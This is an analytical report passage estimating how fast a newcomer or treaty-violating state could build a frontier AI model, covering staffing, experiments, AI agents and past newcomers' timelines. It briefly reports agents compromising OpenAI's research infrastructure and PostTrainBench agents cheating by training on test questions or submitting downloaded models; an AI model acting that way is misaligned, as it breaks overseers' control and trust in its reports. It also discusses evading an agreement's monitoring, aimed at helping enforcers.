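Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the much stronger claim in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that within a few years, new algorithms would be worth more than ten or even a hundred times as many chips. He assumed that efficiency would roughly triple each year, with further gains from post-training, and expected American laboratories to get years ahead because they had stopped publishing. At threefold a year, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build and a hundredfold one about four. A tenfold gain would cut the 189-day run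 to 19 days. Matching that speed with hardware would take 350,000 chips, in racks costing about $19 billion.

The arithmetic is reasonable if one side can keep its methods secret for that long, but the past two years suggest that it can't. Moonshot reported that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from its compute as K2 did a year earlier, and published most of the methods responsible. K3 also came close to the best American models. Chinese researchers may have invented what they needed, learned it from leaks or copied it from American models' answers, and outsiders can't tell in what proportion. Aschenbrenner expected leaks, and thought poor security was the most likely way for China to stay competitive. Secrecy has not kept a well-staffed follower two years behind, but it may still hold back a newcomer that lacks people who can judge which rumours are true.

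### How long the experiments take

Arcee is the best-documented recent case. It adapted other companies' models before training its own first model, which had 4.5 billion parameters. Getting from that model to Trinity Large took just over six months, according to Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto*, and the company trained Nano and Mini along the way as practice. The Decoder reports that Trinity Large's main training run took only 33 days on 2,048 chips, so most of the six months went on preparation, smaller models and false starts. The company's four models cost $20 million in total, including salaries, according to Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*.

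Arcee had help from specialists: Prime Intellect ran its clusters and DatologyAI prepared its data. Trinity Large's training run was also small by frontier standards, at about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or less than 1/300 of Grok 4's. The collapse of the model's experts appeared only at the largest size, so the rehearsals on smaller models didn't reveal it. A team preparing a run the size of Grok 4's would need more steps between its first trials and the final run.

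Chip time wouldn't delay the experiments much. At 35% utilisation, 350 GB300s can finish a trial of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about nine hours, and the full cluster could run 100 such trials at a time. A thousand trials, ten rehearsals of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and two of 10<sup>25</sup> would take 15 days on the full cluster, or 35 days at 15% utilisation. The large laboratories spend far more compute on experiments, but much of that goes to searching for methods nobody has found yet.

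For a well-informed team that copies a published design, two to three months seems enough for a model at the level of DeepSeek-R1. For a run the size of Grok 4's, four to eight months is more realistic, including time to recover from one failed start. Most of that time would go into deciding what to test, finding bugs and working out why a rehearsal failed. A team that insisted on its own architecture could take much longer. These estimates are judgements based mainly on Arcee.

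The earlier schedule allowed the unprepared owner six months for experiments. If they took four, the project would finish only one month sooner, because the training data wouldn't be ready until month 11. If they took eight, it would finish two months later than scheduled.

A team can also do much of this work before it has a large cluster. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would allow groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s could complete one of the largest tests behind the design of K2's attention heads in about 16 hours. The agreement would ban many such tests as research into better methods, but inspectors would be unlikely to detect them.

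## Experienced staff, and how far AI agents can replace them

When the first runs of Trinity Large failed, Arcee's engineers had to decide which fixes to try and when to start again. People learn to make such decisions mainly by making them, and few people have made them on a large run.

### Which jobs need experience

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 lists 18 core contributors to pretraining. Separate people led the work on supercomputing, networking, speed, datasets, architecture and the optimiser. One person was responsible for finding hardware errors, another for finding software errors, and a third for carrying out the run.

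A good engineer can learn many of these jobs without having worked on a large run, because the mistakes also show up in small ones. An engineer who divides the model badly among chips will see the low speed within minutes. Someone who filters text badly can train a small model on it and see worse test scores the next day.

Other mistakes, like the one that made Trinity Large's experts collapse, appear only at full size or after weeks of training. A newcomer most needs experienced people to tell a hardware fault from a bad setting, to decide whether a jump in the loss calls for a restart, and to judge when small trials justify starting the main run. Post-training needs similar judgement, because a rising score can be misleading.

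These mistakes are expensive. Racks for 35,000 GB300s cost about $1.9 billion, or roughly $1 million a day if they last five years. A team that discovers a serious fault three months into a run has wasted about $95 million of chip time, so an experienced engineer who prevents one such mistake is worth a very high salary.

### How many people it takes

Author lists give a rough idea of team sizes, although OpenAI and Anthropic no longer publish the details of their training teams.

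| Model | Developer | People named |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | Meta | 19 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI | About 280 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Meta | Over 500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | About 200 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot | Over 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Google | Over 3,000 |

Companies differ in whom they list as contributors to a model. Google credits almost everyone who had anything to do with Gemini, and DeepSeek's list includes about 50 people who labelled data or handled business and legal matters. The lists also leave out most of the outside help. Arcee had only about 30 employees when it trained Trinity Large, but contractors helped.

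A newcomer with good contractors could therefore probably match a given model from a year or two ago with 30 to 50 people. A model near the frontier would take more like 150 to 300. In either case, perhaps 20 people would need to have worked on a large training run before, judging by the number who led GPT-4's pretraining.

Nobody has published a count of the people who have led such runs. Reuters reported in May 2025 that industry estimates of the number of elite researchers behind large language models ranged from a few dozen to about a thousand. Scher and colleagues' figure of thousands or tens of thousands is much higher because it covers everyone with the skills to contribute to the research. If about 20 developers have completed large runs, each with 20 people in leading roles, about 400 people have led one. Including people who have since moved on might double that. A newcomer that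 needed 20 such people would then have to hire between one in 20 and one in 40 of them.

### How experienced people move

Founders of new laboratories have often brought this experience with them. Former OpenAI staff, including the GPT-3 paper's lead author, started Anthropic in 2021. One founder of the French company Mistral had worked on Chinchilla at DeepMind, and the other two came from Meta's Llama team. Kyle Kosic, who helped lead GPT-4's infrastructure work, co-founded xAI in 2023 and returned to OpenAI the next year.

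An established company can also recruit a team by offering very high pay. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that it had made offers on that scale to only a few senior people. The New York Times later reported that one 24-year-old researcher had accepted about $250 million over four years. By late August Meta had hired more than 50 researchers and engineers for its new laboratory, and a few of them had already left.

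Meta's experience suggests that a rich buyer could realistically hire staff in the six months the earlier schedule allows. Paying 20 experienced people $50 million each would cost $1 billion, about half the price of the racks. But Meta was already a famous AI company in California, where employers generally can't stop staff from joining a competitor. Google DeepMind has reportedly required some of its British staff to wait up to a year before doing so.

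A laboratory can also train its own people, as DeepSeek did. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a US think tank, traced the careers of 201 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. They gained experience on DeepSeek's earlier, smaller models. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, many of China's leading AI specialists gained their expertise after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, mostly at Chinese companies. So a country can develop such specialists in under four years, at least if it starts with strong universities and technology companies.

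### Keeping researchers in and shutting them out

China now treats these people as strategic assets. Since early 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad. Nuclear scientists, key university researchers and managers of state companies already faced similar limits, according to the Taiwanese site Newtalk.

On 15 September 2026 China brought in exit bans for people it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). The bans can apply to citizens who break rules on exporting technology. According to the Thai site RYT9, Japan's Kyodo news agency reported that the rules were aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese employees of foreign companies. Kyodo also reported that it was unclear how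 officials would enforce them.

Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. According to Newtalk, this is not a complete ban, and it is unclear how many families it affects. Officials had become more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced Meta to undo. The limits could lead ambitious young researchers to leave before they become important enough for the rules to apply.

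The United States has restricted access to models instead. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic barred its own foreign employees from both models and, because it couldn't check its users' nationality, shut them off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at all American laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the companies objected.

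A lasting ban would affect a large share of the people who build American models. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It recommends vetting employees according to what they can access, with the strictest checks for the few who could copy a model's weights. It warns that researchers will otherwise take their skills to competitors. China already recruits foreign researchers, including some with no previous ties to the country.

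The June episode lasted less than three weeks, too short to show whether many people would leave. But it showed that a government can take away a laboratory's best research tool overnight. A newcomer that relied on rented American models would face the same risk.

### Recruiting in breach of an agreement

A state that planned to break an agreement to stop frontier training would find it easiest to recruit experienced staff before breaking it. Under the agreement, many of these people would have less interesting work, and some would lose their jobs. The state could hire them openly for something the agreement allowed, such as running existing models for customers. The United States, Europe, Japan and Russia worried about a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1992 they agreed to set up a centre in Moscow that would pay former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

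Recruitment would become much harder once other governments discovered the breach. They could threaten to prosecute their own citizens for taking part, or freeze the property of anyone who did. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, these governments would already know many of the people with the right skills. Somebody would probably notice if 20 well-known researchers moved to the same country within a few months.

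The state could still call on its own citizens, foreigners already living there and a few people willing to take the risk. Some could help from abroad, because an experienced engineer can look at a graph of the loss on a video call and suggest a remedy. The state could probably find some advisers this way, but it should not count on hiring a full team after the breach becomes known. Enforcers should pay more attention to the people it hired in the year before than to those it hires afterwards.

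An outsider can also obtain some of this experience without hiring anyone, by stealing a company's records. Lohn points out that companies are writing down more of what their staff know so that AI agents can use it. A thief who once got only a blueprint might now also get instructions for what to do when things go wrong. Ideas already leak through conversation, but these records could reveal far more detail.

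### What agents do inside the laboratories

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents succeed at real work. In October the agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

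This doesn't mean that OpenAI could do without 46% of its researchers, because people chose the tasks and presumably gave the agents those they seemed able to do. The value of a 46% success rate also depends on whether anyone can recognise the failures. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and nobody checks the results, the chance that all five are right is 2%. If someone catches every failure and the agent can try three times, the chance of completing one task rises to 84%, assuming the attempts are independent. Agents are therefore much more useful to a team that can already recognise a good result.

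An earlier OpenAI post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes how the company's researchers work with agents. By mid-August the agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. They were especially good at fixing problems with OpenAI's internal systems. Attendance fell at help sessions that several teams held for researchers, and one team stopped holding them.

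Agents still needed help with harder tasks. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. Planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue and when to scale up a model.

In July OpenAI discovered that the agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. A newcomer that gave agents control of its only cluster would run the same risk and have fewer people able to notice a compromise.

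### Longer tasks and harder judgements

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can do. Its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then see which tasks the model completes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they fit a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>k</sup>)*

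Here *t* is the time the task takes an expert, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

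With a horizon of 27 hours and *k* equal to 1, a model should complete a three-hour task 90% of the time. OpenAI's agents succeeded 46% of the time on tasks of about that length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds an even larger gap at the stricter standard of 80% success, where horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those measured inside Google.

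Part of Naam's gap comes from the extrapolation, but the kind of task matters too. METR's main tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check. Real research tasks often depend on things nobody has written down, such as why the team abandoned a similar idea last year. A newcomer would be somewhere in between. Its agents would have fewer records to consult than OpenAI's do, but they would work with free software they have seen in their training data instead of a private system.

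Agents did worse where success was hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing tests is part of training a model, because a team with bad tests can't tell which of its training recipes is better.

METR has also tried to measure how much AI speeds up research as a whole. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found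 most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic evidently thinks its competitors could learn to use agents better.

If progress continues at this rate, the shortage of experienced researchers may not last. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that during 2027 a leading company will have AI systems it would choose over the world's best human research team. That company would no longer depend on scarce human researchers, but an outsider would benefit only if it could get a similar model.

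### Agents that run a whole training project

Published experiments on complete projects have been small. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) gave agents ten hours and one H100 to turn a small base model into a useful assistant. The agents had to find their own data and choose their methods. The best agent's models scored 23% on average, compared with 51% for the original developers' post-trained versions. On one test of software tool use, however, an agent's model scored 89% and the developer's version 67%.

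Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own work. A newcomer without experienced staff might accept such a result and discover the problem only when people started using the model.

Also in March, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an agent change the code for training a very small language model. The agent ran about 700 experiments over two days and found about 20 improvements, which together cut the training time by 11%. Each experiment took only minutes, so the agent could quickly test one idea after another. It could not do that with a fault that appears only after a month of training on 35,000 chips.

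Today's agents are considerably better than those of March. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. This was a pilot on one task, and people remained in charge throughout, but the task is close to what a newcomer's engineers would do in their first few months.

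### What a newcomer could get from agents today

A newcomer can afford to give its staff a lot of help from AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, and that the heaviest users reached $23,000. Giving 50 people $2,400 worth of AI a day would cost $44 million a year, a small expense for a newcomer that has bought 35,000 chips.

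A state that had broken an agreement would have to run open-weight models on its own chips, where nobody could switch them off. Lohn told Congress's commission in April that Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones, tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model half a year behind can handle tasks about a third as long, or 8.5 hours instead of 27. Such a model would still help a great deal, as Moonshot found with K3's kernels.

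| Job | Could agents do it for a newcomer today? |
|---|---|
| Setting up and speeding up free training software | Largely, because the engineers can measure the speed |
| Writing data filters and running small experiments | Largely, if someone chooses what to compare |
| Watching a run and reporting problems | Largely, once the cluster keeps good records |
| Tracing faults in the cluster | Partly; OpenAI's agents know systems that already work |
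| Writing reliable software to serve a model | Partly, with engineers to test and correct it |
| Designing tests and catching a model that cheats | Unproven |
| Deciding when to stop, restart or scale up a large run | Unproven |

Agents are therefore most useful in the jobs that a good engineer could learn anyway. They reduce the number of people a newcomer needs, perhaps by half for a model at a fixed level, but they don't yet remove the need for the 20 or so who have worked on a large run. A newcomer could try to manage with fewer of these experienced people by asking an agent for advice on each decision. An agent that has read Meta's logbook and Arcee's report would have more information about failed runs than most engineers do, but nobody has publicly tested whether its advice would be good enough to trust with a six-month run.

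In the earlier schedule, the unprepared owner took 21 months to get a usable model. Suppose AI agents let it start with half as many staff, hired in three months instead of six. Suppose they also shorten data preparation from eight months to five and experiments from six to four. The experiments could then begin in month 4, when the cluster is ready, and the final run in month 8. The owner would have a usable model after 17 months. But if its smaller team missed a fault that forced it to restart the run, as in the earlier example, it would lose five months and take 22 in total, one more than in the original schedule.

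## How long newcomers took to reach the frontier

The 21-month schedule for the unprepared owner is a sum of guesses about separate tasks. Several companies have gone from nothing to a strong model since 2023, so we can check the total against how long they took.

### A test for "close to the frontier"

The most useful interval to measure is the time between a company having a large working cluster, say 10,000 AI chips, and releasing a model close to the best of its time. "Close" can be defined loosely enough to include a favourite example, so the benchmark and the allowed lag should be set before any companies are chosen.

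The benchmark here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 tests. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. A model's lag is the time since any model first reached its score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the same definition to a different index. A model counts as a frontier model if its lag is six months or less. For example, xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025, scored 146.9. OpenAI's o3 had reached that level on 16 April, so Grok 4 qualifies with a lag of 2.8 months. The index's data begin in February 2023, so this test makes sense only for models released from 2024 on.

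The table applies the test to the scores Epoch AI had published by August 2026. The last column shows the gap to the best model available on the same day. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a seven-point gap represents about six months of progress.

| Company | Model | Lag in months | Points below the best |
|---|---|---|---|
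| xAI | Grok 3 (February 2025) | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | 3.5 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek | R1 (January 2025) | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 4.4 | 5.2 |
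| Mistral | Large 2 (July 2024) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Mistral | Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark (April 2026) | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | Nova Pro (December 2024) | 20.7 | 12.8 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling (July 2026) | 11.2 | 13.8 |

The figures are approximate. Most scores have a margin of error of two or three points, enough to turn Kimi K2.5's pass into a fail. The lag also depends on the index used. GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June 2026, is 6.9 months behind by Epoch AI's index but 3.4 months behind by the one yaroslavvb used. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reports that the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's April 2026 model about eight months behind, and that estimate agrees well with the table.

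The test also lets through at least one model that it shouldn't. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model from December 2024, passes with a lag of three months, although Microsoft trained it with less than a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. Much of its training text was synthetic, which may have improved its test scores more than its performance in ordinary use.

### Four companies that passed

All the companies in the next table could use published methods. The times are measured from each company's founding because Moonshot and Mistral haven't said when they first had a large cluster.

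| Company | Founded | What it had early on | First model to pass | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | April 2023 | Founders from DeepMind and Meta, €105 million, rented chips | Large 2 | 15 months |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | A hedge fund's money, engineers and about 10,000 A100 chips | V3 | 17 months |
| xAI | March 2023 | Researchers from OpenAI and Google, Elon Musk's backing, rented chips | Grok-2, December 2024 version | 21 months |
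| Moonshot | March 2023 | Founders with well-known research, money from Chinese investors | Kimi K2.5 | 34 months |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Former OpenAI leaders, $2 billion | None by August 2026 | Over 17 months |

xAI gives the cleanest measurement from a cluster to a model. It brought 100,000 H100s online at Memphis, Tennessee, at the start of September 2024, after 122 days of work, and intended them for Grok 3, according to Fortune (2024). Nvidia says that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, as Lockwood notes. xAI announced Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, five and a half months after the whole cluster came online.

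The training computation probably took most of that time. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation would need about 117 days, or nearly four months, to perform. That leaves less than two months for everything else, compared with the four that the earlier schedule gives the prepared owner. xAI was prepared because it had already trained Grok-2 on rented chips, so it had a team, a data set and a recipe before the cluster was ready.

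DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted their sale to China. Counting from then, DeepSeek took more than three years to get close to the frontier, but High-Flyer spent the first two on other work. The 17 months from DeepSeek's founding are a better guide to how long the work takes, although DeepSeek inherited engineers who already knew how to run a large cluster. Its V2 model, from May 2024, was nearly 14 months behind the leaders, and DeepSeek closed almost all of that gap in the next eight months.

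Moonshot improved more gradually. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged Moonshot's K2 Thinking the most capable model from any Chinese developer in November 2025, though still behind the leading American models. Moonshot may have come close to the frontier earlier than the table suggests, because Epoch AI's list leaves out Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Moonshot released on the same day as DeepSeek-R1. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the company raised $2 billion in May 2026, two months before K3. Moonshot was therefore no longer a small start-up when it produced K3, its best model.

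Mistral reached the frontier soonest after its founding, but this was easier because the frontier was advancing slowly at the time. The best score rose by less than four points between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and Mistral Large 2's in July 2024. Large 2 used about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so Mistral could get near the top with the training compute of a model released 16 months earlier. Reasoning models then raised the best score quickly, and by April 2026 Mistral was more than 16 months behind. It had much less money than the leaders, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell whether that was why it fell behind.

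### Companies with plenty of chips that fell behind

Meta had a frontier model in July 2024 and lost its place within a year. In October 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors that the company was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s. That cluster was about the size of xAI's, which makes the two companies a natural experiment. xAI released a model that passed the test five and a half months after its cluster came online, while Meta needed at least 17 months from Zuckerberg's statement.

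The main Llama 4 model, Maverick, scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which had come out three months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training Maverick took 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a seventeenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta never released Behemoth, a much larger version. SemiAnalysis blamed Behemoth's troubles on the way the model split up long texts, a change to the routing of tokens during the training run, poor data and too few tests at smaller sizes. These are faults in the training recipe, which more chips would not fix. Meta also had no reasoning model when Llama 4 came out, seven months after OpenAI had shown its first.

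Reviewers doubted some of Llama 4's published scores. A former Meta executive denied that the company had trained on test questions, according to Fortune (2026), but VentureBeat reports later admissions of gaming benchmarks. Whatever happened, a laboratory that misjudges its own model will find it harder to see what needs fixing.

Meta started again in June 2025. It paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026). The laboratory, staffed partly by expensive recruits hired that summer, rebuilt the architecture, optimiser and data over nine months. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4.

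Meta says the new recipe reaches Maverick's level with less than a tenth of the compute, according to Fortune. That is about what Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year would predict for the whole industry, so Meta seems mostly to have caught up with common practice. *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark as strong on health questions and images but weaker at coding and agent work. The next version, in July, was 6.9 months behind. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 has since beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 6% to 4.8%, on a test of tax work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, although the best model on that test scores 10.8%.

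xAI had its own setback. It planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 and still hadn't done so in early December, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Its engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training, reinforcement learning and running models from scratch, in the programming languages C and C++. That is far longer than the one to three months a newcomer would probably need with free software. The company wasn't short of chips, since it agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power from about 325,000 of them while it trained Grok 5 at the same site.

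Smaller releases went better. According to 华尔街见闻's *马斯克Grok重回牌桌！* (2026), xAI trained Grok 4.5 jointly with Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool. Five weeks later it released Grok 4.6, which had a longer round of extra training and used new demonstrations written by Grok 4.5. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the new version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then about a month old, on one widely used index. But in November, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A company can reach the frontier several times and fall behind again between releases.

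Amazon's Nova Pro was nearly 21 months behind the frontier when it came out in December 2024. Amazon runs the largest cloud business in the world and designs its own AI chips, so a lack of hardware is unlikely to explain the gap. It had also committed $8 billion to Anthropic, whose models it sells to its customers, so it had less reason to give its own model the best people and the most compute. Epoch AI had not scored a later Amazon model by August 2026, so its data can't show whether Amazon has narrowed the gap.

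Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in March 2024, but its contract with OpenAI limited how far it could develop its own models until late 2025. Its first large in-house model, MAI-1-preview, appeared in August 2025, 17 months after it hired the Inflection team. Microsoft trained the model on about 15,000 H100s, and it entered a public ranking based on human votes in 13th place.

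Thinking Machines had both experience and motive. Its founders included OpenAI's former chief technology officer and one of the inventors of ChatGPT, though several of them soon left for Meta and OpenAI. Its first large model, Inkling, took 17 months and was 11 months behind the frontier. According to Gordon, the company used Kimi K2.5 to write some of the early post-training data. The case suggests that experienced founders are not enough, though a company's first model may not predict how well its second will do.

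### How far to trust these intervals

The companies that passed took 15 to 34 months from their founding, and the 21 months in the earlier schedule fall within that range. xAI needed five and a half months once it had a full cluster and a practised team, and Meta needed nine months to rebuild a failing programme. The companies that passed had to wait for chips and money after their founding, while the unprepared owner has both on the first day but lacks their founders.

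Successes are much easier to find than failures. A fairer sample is a group that somebody named before the results were in. In 2024 the Chinese press spoke of six "AI tigers", the start-ups that investors thought most likely to succeed:

| Start-up | Result by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moonshot | Passed in January 2026 |
| Z.ai | Passed in April 2026, seven years after its founding |
| MiniMax | About ten months behind with its best models |
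| StepFun | Not scored by Epoch AI |
| 01.AI | Stopped training very large models |
| Baichuan | Turned to medical AI |

So only two of the six are known to have passed. DeepSeek, which did better than any of them, wasn't on the list. The sample makes newcomers look more successful than they are, because it leaves out those that never raised much money. But all six had trouble buying advanced chips, so their record may understate how well an owner that already has 35,000 would do.

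Most of the fast companies started with people from leading laboratories, as one would expect if know-how were a lasting barrier. DeepSeek, the main exception, relied largely on researchers trained in China and was faster than xAI. But it worked openly, recruiting from the best universities and learning from a research community that read and tested its papers. A secret state programme couldn't advertise its jobs, ask outside engineers about a strange fault or learn from millions of users. It would save some time at the end, because companies often test a finished model for weeks or months before releasing it. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later.

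Because the frontier keeps moving, the time earlier newcomers took to reach it is also a poor guide to how long it would take now. Mistral took 15 months, which would not be enough today without far more compute. Grok 4's training run used more than 20 times as much compute as Mistral Large 2's, and the best score now rises as much in about three months as it did in the 15 months after GPT-4.

Newcomers have done far better at reaching a fixed level of capability than at reaching the frontier. Every 2026 model in Epoch AI's list scores higher than DeepSeek-R1, including those from Mistral, MiniMax and Thinking Machines, and Inkling scores almost as high as GPT-5 did. Many newcomers that failed to reach the frontier still matched the best models of about a year earlier. If models at that level are dangerous, a government that cares about a fixed level of danger should count these newcomers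 as successes.

### Whether efficient methods make up for missing compute

In Epoch AI's list, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1 came out within a month of each other and have nearly equal scores, although Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute. The scores are close partly because R1 had learned to reason before answering, while the version of Grok 3 that Epoch AI scored had not. Such comparisons have led many people to believe that clever labs can keep up without many chips.

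In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI doubts that a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. It considers three ways such a laboratory might try. The laboratory could invent better methods, but testing ideas takes compute too, and richer laboratories can pay researchers more. It could copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can copy its methods as well, and a new training run still takes about three months. It could also train on the leaders' outputs, which helps a follower more than a leader. Epoch AI guesses that this reduces the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. Ai2's Olmo 3, for instance, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, and only part of that gain came from a stronger model's outputs.

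A tenfold shortage sounds hopeless, but a short calculation turns it into a lag of months:

*lag in months = 12 × log(G ÷ S) ÷ log(R)*

*G* is how many times more compute the leader has than the follower, *S* is how many times less compute the follower needs if it trains on the leader's outputs, and *R* is the yearly growth in what the leader's training runs can achieve. By Epoch AI's figures, methods improve about tenfold a year and the compute used in training runs grows fivefold, so *R* is about 50. A follower that knows all the leader's methods but has a tenth of the compute would be 7.1 months behind with no saving from the leader's outputs, or 3.7 months behind with a threefold saving.

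| Follower's position | Methods improve 2× a year | 10× a year | 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's compute | 12 months | 7.1 months | 5 months |
| The same, with a threefold saving | 6.3 months | 3.7 months | 2.6 months |
| A twentieth of the leader's compute | 15.6 months | 9.2 months | 6.5 months |
| The same, with a threefold saving | 9.9 months | 5.8 months | 4.1 months |

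Actual lags fall in this range. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The formula is crude because it assumes that all compute goes into the final run and that methods spread immediately. But it does explain how a laboratory with little compute can be only months behind the leaders, even if Epoch AI is right that it won't match them.

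Kimi K3 is the hardest test of Epoch AI's view, because it appeared three months after the essay. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave it 57 points and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 60. K3 was 4.4 months behind on Epoch AI's index. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed about six months, partly because he expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Both estimates contradict Axios, which announced that America's lead was gone.

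K3's abilities were also uneven. Human voters ranked it first for website design, but it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a mathematics test on which some American models score close to 90%, as The Decoder reports. The British and American testing institutes found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)). An agreement meant to prevent a particular danger would need a test for that danger, because an average over many benchmarks could overstate or understate a model's lag in that area by months.

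DeepSeek's record also supports Epoch AI's view. V4-Pro took only about two and a half times as much compute as R1, while the leaders increased their training compute much faster, and DeepSeek's lag grew from one month to more than eight. R1 came out just after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, when a good new method helped more than usual and few laboratories had mastered it, an opportunity followers can't count on every year.

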